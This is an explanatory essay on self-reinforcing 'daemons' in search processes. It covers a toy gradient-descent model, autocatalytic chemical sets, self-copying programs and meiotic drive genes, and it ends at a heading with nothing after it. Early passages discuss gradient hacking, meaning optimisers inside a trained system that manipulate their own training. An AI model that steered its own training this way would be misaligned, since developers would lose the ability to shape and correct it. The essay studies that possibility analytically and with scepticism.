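Each wave in the model varies along every coordinate, so adding coordinates packs the crests closer together. With 16 side coordinates, neighbouring crests are typically about 1.1 units apart, measured straight across them. With 1,000, they are about 0.14 units apart, less than the length of one step. If a single pattern came to dominate, the ball would tend to jump across its hollows instead of settling into one. A daemon might therefore fail to form because the steps are too long, and shorter steps might let it form again.

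The extra coordinates could also make the ball look stuck when it isn't. Noise alone would make the combined sideways slope across 1,000 directions as large as the main pull after about 400 steps. Because the step length is fixed, the ball would then slow down along $x_0$ whether or not any pattern was reinforcing itself. With 16 side coordinates, the sideways slope would take more than 25,000 steps to grow that large from noise alone.

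| | Original run | One-dimensional rerun | Mini's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side coordinates | 16 | 1 | 1,000 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| Steps | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Typical distance between crests (estimate) | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| Steps for noise alone to make the ripples as steep along $x_0$ as the main pull (estimate) | over 400,000 | about 500 | about 400,000 |
| Reported result | Stuck from about step 4,000 | Stuck with some seeds, not with others | Apparently approaching a minimum |

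Mini was right to doubt the settings, and the run doesn't show whether daemons persist or disappear in high dimensions. A fair comparison would need many runs at several sizes, with the step length and the waves adjusted so that a step always covers about the same fraction of a ripple.

### What the formula had built in

The original run shows that a self-reinforcing pattern can capture gradient descent on a fixed landscape. Nothing in the program plans, and the ripples are only sine waves. One reader twice suspected a flaw in the formula, and both times found that its design already avoided the problem. Later in 2020, Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* cited the model as a concrete example in the context of gradient descent. But that essay is about optimisers inside a trained system that "hack" the search, and a ripple is not an optimiser.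 The model shows that gradient descent has this kind of weakness, but not that a network could learn to exploit it.

The run also doesn't show how common daemons are. The loop needs a pattern to push in the direction in which it grows, and a commenter asked why that would happen in a natural search problem. The commenter said it might happen by chance, or because the patterns were clever enough to find such directions, but that in this model it was "rigged a bit". DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was "pretty contrived" and said it didn't reveal much about how often daemons occur in real life.

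The formula favours daemons even more than this exchange suggests, because a pattern is equally strong whether its coordinate is positive or negative. About half the patterns might be expected to push their own coordinate towards zero at first, but this does not make them fade out for good. If pattern 7 pushes $x_7$ downwards from +5, it weakens until $x_7$ reaches zero. The jolts will sooner or later carry $x_7$ below zero, and the same downward push then makes the pattern stronger again, upside down. So any pattern whose waves push its own coordinate steadily in one direction has a side on which it reinforces itself. In a landscape that nobody had designed, a pattern might have no such side, or no coordinate that controlled its strength at all.

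Pope called the scenario "extremely unnatural" and unlike anything in normal deep learning practice. That is a fair description of the formula, but an artificial example can still show that something is possible. It is less clear whether anyone could build a similar example inside a neural network. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports failed attempts, over a reasonable amount of time, to make small gradient hackers by hand, though it says a lack of creativity might be the reason. A gradient hacker is also harder to build than a ripple that happens to push the right way.

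## What must a search space be like for a self-reinforcing loop to start?

*Demons in Imperfect Search* suggests only that the search space must be fairly rich and have some structure. It ends with the open questions of whether anyone can quantify the instability behind daemons, and which parameters matter. DaemonicSigil wrote a formula in which a loop was very likely to appear, but Wentworth wanted to know when daemons form without a formula that favours them.

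There is no general answer yet, but origin-of-life researchers have worked out similar thresholds in models where molecules or programs help make more of themselves, and some of their results are exact.

### Patterns that go on steering

Wentworth gave a partial answer in the comments under the essay. In some landscapes, a bump that steers the ball well now will tend to keep steering it further along. In others, the surface is noise with low spatial correlation, so the height at one point gives almost no information about the height nearby. Wentworth thought such noise would not produce daemons.

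The ridge that pushes the ball a tenth further from its line at every step shows why correlation matters. Suppose the ground is so irregular that each step is equally likely to add a tenth of the distance or take a tenth away. One step of each kind leaves the ball at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of its earlier distance. After 50 steps of each kind, a ball that started 1 centimetre from the line is about 6 millimetres from it, whereas 100 steps of steady outward push would have taken it more than 100 metres away. But if the push keeps the same direction for 50 steps at a time, the ball can get more than a metre away before the direction changes.

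So the relevant quantity is probably the ratio of the time a pattern keeps pushing the same way to the time the ball's displacement takes to double (about seven steps in this example). This ratio is very high for DaemonicSigil's ripples, because they repeat almost unchanged.

Correlation alone can't be enough, though. A smooth bowl is highly correlated, but a ball in it rolls to the bottom. The landscape also has to contain patterns that steer the ball in different ways. Wentworth offered no calculation or simulation for the claim about noise, but one could test it in DaemonicSigil's program by replacing the waves with new random ones every few units.

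### How much catalysis does a loop need?

Wentworth's chemical example depends on molecules that alter the barriers between states. A catalyst is a molecule that lowers the barrier to a reaction without being used up. Few molecules catalyse their own production, but a group can do it together. If A speeds up the formation of B, and B speeds up the formation of A, both become more common. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, called such groups autocatalytic sets and argued that they should appear in any sufficiently varied mixture of molecules that can act as catalysts.

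*Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2019) gives two requirements for an autocatalytic set. Every reaction in the set must have a catalyst that the set produces or the environment supplies. The set must also be able to build all its ingredients from a "food set" of simple molecules in the environment. Chemists have built small examples in the laboratory, including one with nine peptides (short protein chains) and one with up to 16 catalytic RNA molecules.

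Kauffman's argument depends on counting. In the simplest version, the molecules are strings of 0s and 1s with a maximum length $n$, and each reaction joins two strings or cuts one in two. There are about $2^{n+1}$ different strings and about $(n-2)\,2^{n+1}$ reactions, so the number of reactions grows faster than the number of molecules. Each molecule has the same small probability $p$ of catalysing any given reaction. On average, then, a molecule catalyses

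$$f = p\,(n-2)\,2^{n+1}$$

reactions, and this number rises steeply as longer strings become possible. In *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth*, Kauffman describes what follows. At first the catalysed reactions are isolated. Then pairs and clusters of them appear, and eventually a few more catalysed reactions link the clusters into one large network, which will contain an autocatalytic set.

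Autocatalytic sets appear suddenly as the maximum string length increases. In *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets*, Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel (2011) set $p$ to one in 100,000, generated many random networks and searched them for these sets. No network contained one when strings had at most 12 symbols, but 98% did when the maximum was 13. The formula gives about 0.8 catalysed reactions per molecule for a maximum of 12 and 1.8 for 13. The level of catalysis at which half the networks contain a set is about 1.3, and it rises only to about 1.5 for a maximum of 20.

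Critics objected that Kauffman's original argument needed far too much catalysis, because the number of reactions each molecule had to catalyse grew exponentially with the maximum molecule length (*Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions*, 2016). Later simulations and proofs showed that linear growth is enough.

However, that result depends on a lenient definition, which allows a reaction to happen slowly without its catalyst until the rest of the set has produced some. *Random autocatalytic networks* shows that the required level of catalysis is exponentially higher if every catalyst must exist before the reaction that needs it can run. An autocatalytic set therefore usually needs a few lucky uncatalysed reactions to start it, much as the ball needs jolts to carry it onto a ridge.

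These calculations establish when a loop exists in principle, but they don't fully answer Wentworth's question. Hordijk and colleagues regard an autocatalytic set as necessary but not sufficient for early biochemistry, because their search ignores how fast the reactions run and whether side reactions destroy the products. The sets are also very large when they first become likely, unlike a chance bump beside the ball's path. For $p$ of one in 100,000, the average set contained about 14,000 of the roughly 16,000 kinds of molecule.

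Small loops become typical if every molecule can form directly from food. With the same $p$, a mixture then needs about 50,000 kinds of molecule before a set is likely, but the average set has only about four members. Direct formation from food is also an assumption of a model that follows a loop as it grows.

### The first loop and its takeover

The physicists Sanjay Jain and Sandeep Krishna built that model to study how a chemical organisation could arise in a pond on the early Earth. In their *Graph Theory and the Evolution of Autocatalytic Networks*, the pond holds $s$ kinds of molecule. An arrow from one kind to another means the first catalyses production of the second. Each possible arrow exists with probability $p$, and no kind catalyses itself. A program then repeats three steps.

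1. It keeps the arrows fixed and lets the populations change until each kind's share of the total settles down.
2. It removes one of the kinds with the smallest share, choosing at random if several are tied.
3. It adds a new kind with fresh random arrows, each again with probability $p$.

In step 1, the share $x_i$ of kind $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j c_{ij}x_j - x_i \sum_{k,j} c_{kj}x_j$$

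where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if kind $j$ catalyses kind $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum is the growth that a kind gets from its catalysts. The other term shrinks every share in proportion, so that the shares always add up to 1.

At first the arrows form only chains, and no chain lasts. The molecule at the end of the longest chain outgrows everything else, including the molecules that support it. Their shares fall to zero, so the program soon removes one of them, and the molecule at the end loses its support.

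A loop is different because its members support each other. If A and B catalyse each other, each ends up with a large share, while any kind they don't support, directly or indirectly, ends up with none. Step 2 therefore removes one of the unsupported kinds, and the loop is safe as long as any of them remain.

The waiting time for the first loop follows from the chance that a newcomer creates one. A new kind has about $s$ possible partners, and with each of them there is a probability $p^2$ of arrows in both directions. (Longer loops are much rarer when $p$ is small.) A loop therefore takes on average

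$$\tau_a = \frac{1}{p^2 s}$$

replacements to appear. Once the loop and its followers number $s_1$, a new kind has a probability of about $p s_1$ of receiving an arrow from one of them and joining. The more members there are, the faster the group recruits, so it grows exponentially. To grow from $s_0$ members to all $s$ kinds takes about

$$\tau = \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{s}{s_0}$$

replacements. With 100 kinds and $p = 0.0025$, the average wait is 1,600 replacements, and a loop of two then needs about 400 × ln 50, or 1,565 more. In one run with these settings, the first loop formed at replacement 2,854, and its group included every kind by replacement 3,880. In another, from Jain and Krishna's *Autocatalytic Sets and the Growth of Complexity in an Evolutionary Model*, the corresponding figures were 1,643 and 2,589. Both runs show the same three phases as DaemonicSigil's ball: a long random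 stretch, rapid growth and a plateau.

By these formulas, halving $p$ would double the growth time but quadruple the wait for the first loop.

Jain and Krishna ran a control in which step 2 removed any kind at random instead of one of the least common. Loops still formed by chance, but they didn't last, and the number of arrows stayed close to its starting value. A loop can therefore grow because it affects what the program removes next.

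The model's assumptions favour a loop. Jain and Krishna wrote in the rule that spares common molecules, and they assumed unlimited raw materials, an assumption that *Modeling pre-biotic self-organization* (2013) sets out to remove. The mathematics is also incomplete. Kuehn (2019), in *Multiscale Dynamics of an Adaptive Catalytic Network*, proved that the shares settle down in step 1 for almost any starting mixture, but left the formulas for the loop's arrival and takeover as conjectures supported by approximate calculations. Jain and Krishna's simulations are good evidence that these formulas are about right for the range of settings they tested.

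The takeover is not permanent, because once every kind belongs to the group, the program has to remove a member, and sometimes that member is essential. In 1.55 million replacements with these settings, Jain and Krishna counted 701 crashes that wiped out more than half of the kinds. In 136 of them, the core loop broke and no other loop remained. In 476, a different loop became the core.

Some of the rivals won because the old loop fed them and got nothing back. If both loops would grow equally fast alone, the new one then outgrows the old one and drives it extinct. In 235 of the crashes, the core lost a vital member and a loop that had existed for some time among the followers took over. Each time, the new core had a lower growth rate than the old one had before the loss. Loops therefore compete here, as Wentworth's account of a secondary optimiser requires, but the competition doesn't reliably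 produce stronger loops.

### Gains and copying errors

A molecule in Jain and Krishna's model stays the same until the program removes it. Genes and self-copying programs last by being copied, which introduces errors. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many errors a self-copying sequence can tolerate.

Take a pattern of $N$ symbols that produces $\sigma$ times as many copies as its competitors. If the chance of an error is $\mu$ for each symbol, a fraction $(1-\mu)^N$ of the copies are perfect. Suppose that any error destroys the advantage, and ignore the rare errors that restore it. The pattern then holds its place only if

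$$\sigma(1-\mu)^N > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N < \frac{\ln \sigma}{-\ln(1-\mu)}$$

With an error rate of 1% and a tenfold advantage, the limit is about 229 symbols. A pattern of 100 symbols copies itself perfectly 37% of the time, so it still has an effective advantage of 3.7. At 300 symbols, only 5% of copies are perfect, about half as many as the pattern needs to persist. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes how, beyond the limit, the best sequence disappears and the population drifts among the possible sequences.

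A bigger advantage raises the limit only slowly. The pattern would need a hundredfold advantage to double the limit to 458 symbols, and in general the required advantage rises exponentially with length, according to *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*. Halving the error rate would also roughly double the limit. So would making half of the errors harmless, according to a formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*.

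The figure of 229 assumes a landscape with a single sharp peak, where one sequence is good and all the others are equally bad. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) warns against applying the relation between length and error rate to other landscapes. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* explains that some of them have no threshold, and the population's fitness falls gradually as errors become more common. *Random matrices and localization in the quasispecies theory* (2011) considers a rugged landscape with many peaks the most realistic, but most of the exact results are for the single peak.

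The limit applies to daemons that exist as copies, such as genes. A wall on a fixed landscape makes no copies, so it has no copying errors. The nearest equivalent to those errors is the jolts, which can knock the ball off a ridge before the ridge has drawn it far enough in.

### Self-copying programs among random ones

Eigen's calculation starts from a pattern that already copies itself, and Jain and Krishna's program contains a rule that protects whatever is common. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues used neither. They filled a "soup" with random programs and gave it no measure of fitness.

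One of their languages is BFF, a version of the very small programming language Brainfuck. Each program is a string of 64 bytes. The computer picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as a single program, then cuts it in half and puts both halves back. A running BFF program can read and write the whole joined string, so it can change both itself and its partner. At first almost nothing useful happened, but within 16,000 rounds self-copying programs had taken over the soup in 40% of the runs.

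Self-copiers also arose when the researchers switched off random mutation. After making short runs to check whether the initial random programs could explain the result, they concluded that the copiers came from programs interacting and rewriting themselves. Self-copying programs are possible in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, but the researchers never saw one arise.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, overturned part of this. In the original experiment, the researchers noticed self-copiers only after a takeover, when the soup had become so repetitive that it compressed well. The follow-up team built a detector that tests individual programs. It runs a program next to random bytes, runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and after five such generations checks how much of the program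 is left. This let them compare the soup with much simpler ways of finding a self-copier.

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, bytes as common as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
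| The same, with one extra byte value that helps a program line up its copy | 94,000 |

The soup outperforms uniformly random strings at finding self-copiers by a factor of about six, but it does worse than random strings with a better mix of bytes. It also does worse than a gentler process that changes only one byte in 200 at a time, if that process uses the best mix from the table. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF isn't an unusually powerful way to find self-copiers.

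Self-copiers still need interaction between programs to spread. A program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite, so random mutation of separate programs can't lead to a takeover. Knierim and colleagues also ran an experiment that blocked interactions with long histories of merging. Merging happens when a program copies a stretch of bytes that no earlier step had copied together. Self-copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under tight limits, but they no longer took over the soup. A self-reinforcing loop can therefore be easy to find in a search space and still never dominate the search.

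Both papers used a language in which copying is fairly easy. If one random string in 29 million copies itself, a self-copier will appear by chance fairly soon. In a language where the shortest self-copier is much longer, one might take too long to appear, which could be why none arose in SUBLEQ.

A language's expressive power doesn't guarantee self-copiers either. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. This automaton can carry out any computation, but the paper proves that it can't sustain self-replication. Its computations run on moving "heads" that mark the cells they pass through. A head stops for good if it reaches another's marks or comes close to another head. Heads therefore can't pass information to one another, which they would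 have to do to produce working copies. Wentworth's condition of a rich search space is too weak if "rich" only means that complicated patterns can exist.

The soups described so far have no objective, so a self-copier in them can't make a search worse at its task. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave each program the task of calculating the value of a given polynomial. The programs had 32 bytes and ran on an emulated Z80, a simple microprocessor. When running time carried no penalty, a program that got three test inputs right was certain to be selected for an interaction, while one that failed had a 30% chance. The system itself didn't copy successful programs, so self-copiers eventually replaced programs that solved their task but couldn't copy themselves.

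The first self-copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. They displaced programs that could do the calculations, so the number of solved tasks fell. Then a self-copier that needed only a few bytes to copy itself took over. The rest of the program could hold code for the task, so the number of solved tasks recovered and kept rising. These results are averages over 100 runs.

For a while, the early self-copiers were daemons, because they steered the search towards more of themselves and made it worse at its task. But the compact self-copiers, which survived mutations better, replaced them. This happened even when the researchers removed the reward for solving tasks, though more slowly. When the researchers removed the instruction that made compact copying easy, the early self-copiers were consistently replaced only if the reward was present. Without the reward, the replacement was still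 incomplete after ten million rounds. So an outer search's objective can help to displace a daemon, at least when a rival that copies itself better also has room to do the task.

### Four conditions for a loop

These cases suggest that a loop needs persistence, variation, influence on what the search samples next, and a gain that exceeds its losses. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

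The best-supported condition is that a loop can influence what the search does next. When Jain and Krishna removed that influence by choosing at random which molecules to eliminate, their loops stopped growing. Programs kept separate from one another never take over a soup, no matter how many self-copiers mutation produces, and Cotler and colleagues proved that self-replication is impossible in a system where the heads can't affect one another. None of these systems is a loss landscape, but the two-ridge calculation in the rolling-ball story implies the same condition.

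A pattern that exists as copies must make good copies faster than it loses them, or it will disappear. How many errors it can survive is less certain, because that depends on the landscape.

Variation matters in the chemical models, where allowing one more symbol in the longest strings raises the chance of an autocatalytic set from zero to 98%. But the amount needed differs greatly between models. In one, 16,000 kinds of molecule were enough, while another with the same probability of catalysis needed 50,000. The number of candidates in a search space is therefore a poor guide to whether it will produce a loop.

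Persistence is the condition with the weakest evidence in the setting Wentworth cared about most. The chains in Jain and Krishna's model show that a pattern fails to establish itself if the things it depends on keep disappearing. It is plausible that a landscape of uncorrelated noise would produce no daemons, but this is still a conjecture.

Nobody has shown that the four conditions are sufficient together. They describe what a loop needs to grow once it exists. How long a loop takes to appear is a separate question. One appeared after about 1,600 replacements in Jain and Krishna's pond and 5 million tested programs in BFF, but none had appeared in SUBLEQ when the experiment ended.

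## How do genes capture the process that selects them?

The best-measured daemons are genes that bias evolution's sampling step in their own favour. Biologists can measure the bias by counting how many offspring inherit each variant of a gene.

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. When they make eggs or sperm, a kind of cell division called meiosis puts one of the two copies into each. Each copy usually has a 50% chance of getting into a particular egg or sperm, whatever its effect on the organism. As long as the chances are equal, a variant can become more common only by luck or by helping its carriers survive and reproduce.

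Some gene variants get into more than the usual half of their carriers' offspring. Biologists call this meiotic drive, and the variants drivers. Drive can easily outweigh ordinary selection. A rare variant that gives its carriers 5% more offspring becomes 5% more common each generation. One that gets into 95% of the offspring instead of 50% becomes 90% more common, so it can spread even if it does its carriers a lot of harm.

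### Poison and antidote in mice

The t haplotype, the block of mouse genes that poisons rival sperm, takes up about a third of one chromosome. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026), Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues describe how the block then gives the sperm that carry it an advantage. Some of its genes become active before the two kinds of sperm separate, so their products can reach both. These products disrupt a protein that controls the sperm's tail. The block also produces an antidote, but this appears late and stays inside the sperm that made it, so only sperm with the block recover, and only partly.

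As a result, males with one copy pass the block to 90–100% of their offspring, while females pass it to the usual half. But mice with two copies of the same version usually die in the womb, and males with two different versions are sterile (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011, *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*).

### A race to the egg in maize

A driver can also spread without killing anything. Female meiosis produces four cells and only one of them leads to an egg, so a chromosome gains by ending up in that cell. In maize the four cells form a row, and the egg comes from the lowest.

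Some maize plants have an abnormal chromosome 10 with large knobs, which are long stretches of repeated DNA. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* explains how the knobs get to the end of the row.

1. Before the first division, each chromosome consists of two identical strands. The abnormal chromosome and its ordinary partner swap sections, which leaves each with one knobbed strand and one plain strand.
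2. The first division sends one of the two chromosomes up and the other down.
3. In the second division, motor proteins encoded on the abnormal chromosome pull the knobs outwards faster than the cell's usual machinery moves the other strands. The knobs arrive in the top and bottom cells, and the plain strands stay in the middle.

Without the swap, both knobbed strands go to the same cell in the first division, so a knob reaches the lowest cell only half the time. If a swap happened in two thirds of cells, a knob would get into 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or 83%, of the eggs. The measured figure is 70% to 83%, according to Presgraves and colleagues.

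### How far could a driver spread?

Suppose that a driver makes up a share $p$ of all the copies of a gene in a population. If the animals mate at random, a share $p^2$ of the young have two copies of the driver and a share $2p(1-p)$ have one. Suppose also that carriers of one copy are healthy and pass the driver to a share $k$ of their offspring, while two copies reduce survival by $s$. In the next generation, the driver's share is

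$$p' = \frac{p^2(1-s) + 2p(1-p)k}{1 - sp^2}$$

The top line counts the driver copies that the survivors pass on, and the bottom line is the share of the young that survive.

While the driver is rare, its frequency grows by a factor of $2k$ per generation, however harmful it is to have two copies. When one gene copy in 1,000 is a driver, only about one driver copy in 1,000 is in an animal that has two, so the harm does little to slow the driver's spread until the driver is common.

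If $s$ is greater than $2k-1$, the driver's share stops changing at

$$p = \frac{2k-1}{s}$$

With $k = 0.95$ and two copies always lethal ($s = 1$), the driver settles at a frequency of 0.9, where it kills 0.9², or 81%, of all offspring. Starting from one copy in 1,000, it would make up half of all copies after about 11 generations.

A less harmful driver can take over. If two copies only halve survival ($s = 0.5$), the driver replaces every other variant, and the population's survival rate falls by half. A variant that didn't bias the draw would now be much better for the animals, but it can't spread. Its carriers survive twice as well as the rest, but they pass it to only 5% of their offspring, a tenth of its fair share, so its frequency falls to a fifth of its previous value each generation. This is lock-in, in which a search can no longer leave a pattern even though better candidates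 exist.

The idealised formula assumes that the driver works in both sexes, that no chromosome resists it and that carriers of one copy suffer no harm. Most known drivers work in only one sex.

### Why do so few mice carry it?

If only males drive, and two copies are lethal, the share of carriers among the surviving young settles at

$$H = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the share of offspring to which a carrier male passes the driver. With $m = 0.9$, about 67% of the surviving young should be carriers. Real mice are a long way from this.

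| | Newborns carrying the driver | Embryos it kills |
|---|---|---|
| Drive in both sexes, $k = 0.95$ | 95% | 81% |
| Drive in males only, $m = 0.9$ | 67% | 20% |
| Mice in a Swiss barn | 11.8% | under 1% (estimate) |

The last row comes from *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020), which followed free-living mice for four and a half years. In the earlier study, Manser and colleagues had noted that the t haplotype typically makes up 5% to 15% of the copies in wild populations, against a predicted 33%, so the barn is not unusual.

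The main reason in the barn seems to be that females often mate with several males. At least 47% of 682 litters had more than one father. Multiple mating hurts the driver because the driver succeeds by disabling sperm. A male that passes the block to 90% of his offspring has about 56% as many working sperm as an ordinary male. If sperm count alone decided paternity, he would father 36% of the young when competing with one ordinary male (0.56 / 1.56). In laboratory trials such males fathered only 11%, so even the sperm that carry the antidote must be in poor condition.

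With that handicap, the later model predicts that the driver will die out if more than 58% of litters come from females that mated with several males. The best estimate for the barn is 61%, and the driver was becoming rarer there. However, the margins of error overlap (52% to 74% for the threshold and 56% to 66% for the barn), so the model is consistent with the decline but doesn't show that extinction was certain.

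Manser and colleagues expected females to have evolved to mate with more males, since a carrier female that mates only with a carrier male loses about 40% of her litter. They found no sign of this, though they could have missed a small effect because few such matings occurred. Mating with several males may therefore not be a defence against the driver, even though it holds the driver back. The driver gains an advantage within a carrier male by damaging his other sperm, but this damage makes him less able to compete with other males to fertilise eggs.

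Maize shows a similar gap between prediction and measurement. The formula for $H$ still applies if only females drive. With 70% drive, the low end of the measured range, it predicts that about 35% of plants should be carriers if two copies are lethal. Two copies are less harmful than that, yet only about 6% of maize lines have the abnormal chromosome. Harm to carriers of one copy could explain this, as could inbreeding, which brings two copies together more often. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* (Hall and Dawe, 2017) accordingly includes separate harmful effects on seeds, pollen and the survival of young plants.

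### When does a gene for more sons run away?

Wentworth illustrates the loop with a gene that biases its carriers towards having sons, so that the population becomes more and more male until the species dies out, but most genes for having sons would not have this effect. *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) starts from Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. If there are three males for every female, the average female has three times as many children as the average male, because every child has one father and one mother. Parents who produce daughters then have more grandchildren, so genes for having daughters spread and genes for having sons become rarer until the sexes are equal again.

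The exception is a gene on the Y chromosome, which fathers pass only to their sons. A Y chromosome that disables sperm not carrying it passes to all of a male's offspring instead of half. The growing shortage of females doesn't favour other Y chromosomes over it, because every male faces the same shortage. Ngo had doubted Wentworth's example for Fisher's reason, but withdrew the objection after reading about such a case.

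Hamilton worked out what would happen if one male in 1,000 had such a Y and each female had two offspring. A male with the driving Y has twice as many sons as other males, so the ratio of driving to ordinary Y chromosomes doubles in every generation. The population would look fairly healthy for most of the time before it died out. Starting from 1,000 females, about 970 would be left after five generations, about 410 after ten and fewer than one after 15.

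A driving X chromosome spreads about a third as fast as a driving Y, because an X spends only a third of its generations in males, where this kind of drive happens. It also produces extra daughters, so the population may grow at first. Biologists often find driving X chromosomes in wild fruit flies, whereas Hamilton knew of only one striking case resembling a driving Y, in a mosquito. He thought species with a Y likely to mutate this way might not last long.

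The predicted collapse comes from a calculation that assumes males compete for mates across the whole population. If animals mate mostly with their neighbours, a group with a driving Y dies out and ordinary animals can move into the empty space. Wentworth's example therefore needs two more conditions, that the gene gains by producing sons and that nothing else stops it first.

### Drivers that fall apart

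Recombination, in which matching chromosomes swap sections, can stop a driver. For example, a driver may consist of a poison gene and an antidote gene that start on the same chromosome. The poison kills every sperm without the antidote, and recombination separates the two genes in a share $r$ of sperm. Among the survivors, a share $1-r$ have both genes and a share $r$ have only the antidote.

If $r$ is 0.05, the poison gene gets into 95% of the offspring. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, $r$ is 0.5, and the antidote still gets into all the offspring, but the poison gene gets into exactly half and so gains nothing. Swaps also put the poison gene on chromosomes that lack the antidote, and these chromosomes destroy the sperm that carry them. *Meiotic drive mechanisms* (Courret, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls them "suicide" chromosomes.

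Elmore describes recombination as the main way genomes keep their genes working for the organism. Because meiosis reshuffles genes, a gene may not have the same partners in the next generation. Selection therefore favours variants that help almost any organism carrying them over those that need a particular partner gene.

Drivers therefore tend to survive where swaps are rare, such as on sex chromosomes. Others come with inversions, which are stretches of a chromosome that have flipped and no longer swap properly with their partner. The t haplotype has five inversions. Once a driver is established, an inversion that holds its parts together can spread with it. A nearby gene that strengthens the drive can also spread if it stays with the driver. The t haplotype now includes at least four separate driving genes, and Presgraves and colleagues find inversions in similar gene complexes in fruit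 flies, maize and fungi.

The added genes and inversions are the best evidence from nature for the most worrying part of Wentworth's account, that a daemon can get better at exploiting the search. They show selection improving the driver itself, whereas the formula above has a fixed $k$ and so describes a driver that only becomes more common.

The improvement also lets harmful mutations build up, because evolution can't easily separate them from nearby genes where chromosomes don't swap sections. The t haplotype has accumulated lethal and sterilising mutations, which increase $s$ and so keep it from taking over completely.

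### The parliament of genes

Most genes gain nothing from a driver on another chromosome, but they leave fewer copies when it reduces the number of offspring their carriers have. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the rest of the genome therefore has a common interest in suppressing drivers, and compared the genome to a "parliament of genes" in which the majority usually wins.

A gene that suppresses a driver can spread faster when the driver does more damage. In the idealised population where 81% of the young die, an animal's mate contributes a driver 90% of the time. If the animal also has one copy of the driver, a gene elsewhere that restores the fair draw reduces the share of its eggs or sperm containing the driver from 95% to 50%. This raises the share of its young that survive from 14.5% to 55%. When the driver makes up only 1% of copies, the same gene raises survival from 99.05%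 to 99.5%.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled a related contest, in which a "distorter" gene gets into more offspring by changing a trait of the organism. A suppressor, a gene that counters the distorter, spreads if suppression harms the organism less than the distorted trait does. In one of their examples, suppression reduces an organism's offspring by 15%, and the suppressor spreads against any distorter that gets into more than about 63% of offspring. Weaker distorters persist but do less harm. Selection also tends to make distorters stronger, which makes suppression more likely.

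Scott and West leave out drivers that gain only by disabling rival sperm, so their result can't be applied directly to the t haplotype. Their model also assumes that a suitable suppressor is likely to arise by mutation, as has happened in some species. Males of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* have over 80% daughters if a gene called *Dox* on their X chromosome is active, but a modified copy of *Dox* on another chromosome usually silences it by producing small RNA molecules. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveys 90 strains of another fruit fly for defences against a sperm-killing driver. The sequence that the driver attacks was mostly still there, but suppressors elsewhere in the genome were widespread.

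Suppressors don't always serve the common interest. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene that makes an antidote to another gene's poison but protects only the spores that inherit it. It restrains the driver but also uses the driver's poison to end up in more than its fair share of the surviving spores.

Some drivers seem to have escaped suppression. The t haplotype is probably between 1.5 and 2 million years old, and biologists have found no clear suppressor of it in wild mice, although there are reports of suppressors in laboratory strains. *Ancient gene drives* treats such cases as a paradox, because in theory a driver should soon either take over or disappear. Presgraves and colleagues consider it an open question why suppressors evolve readily against some drivers and not others. The parliament of genes is therefore a tendency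 that depends on the right mutation arising.

### How common is meiotic drive?

*Mechanisms, Machinery, and Dynamics of Chromosome Segregation in Zea mays*, a 2024 review of maize genetics, calls meiotic drive rare. In their 2026 review, Presgraves and colleagues argue that it is much more common than biologists used to think. They point out that researchers have found drivers in virtually every major group they have studied closely in the laboratory, including plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals.

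The two views can be reconciled because drive may be rare among genes and still occur in a large share of species. Most genes in most species obey the fair draw, as *Genetic and environmental influences on the distributions of three chromosomal drive haplotypes* also notes, but maize alone has at least three drive elements, according to the same study.

Drivers are also easy to miss. A researcher would need to check roughly 10,000 offspring to tell a driver that gets into 51% of them from a fair variant. Yet if it did no harm, that driver could go from one copy in 1,000 to half of all copies in about 350 generations. Ordinary crosses don't reveal a driver that a suppressor has silenced, or one that has completely taken over, because no competing variants remain. In fruit flies, researchers know of more than 20 drivers on sex chromosomes but only one on another chromosome, partly because drivers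 on sex chromosomes can produce families of daughters, which are easy to notice.

Presgraves and colleagues suggest looking for traces of past drive in DNA sequences. This has worked at least once. In 1992 the biologist Laurence Hurst predicted that a fruit fly gene called *Stellate* was an old driver, based on its genetic features, and experiments published in 2025 confirmed that it can still bias the sex ratio. Many of the other candidates have not yet been tested this way, and the reviewers themselves call the general importance of drive a "hunch". Drivers that harm their carriers certainly exist, but their total effect on evolution is uncertain.

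### Elmore's comparison with machine learning

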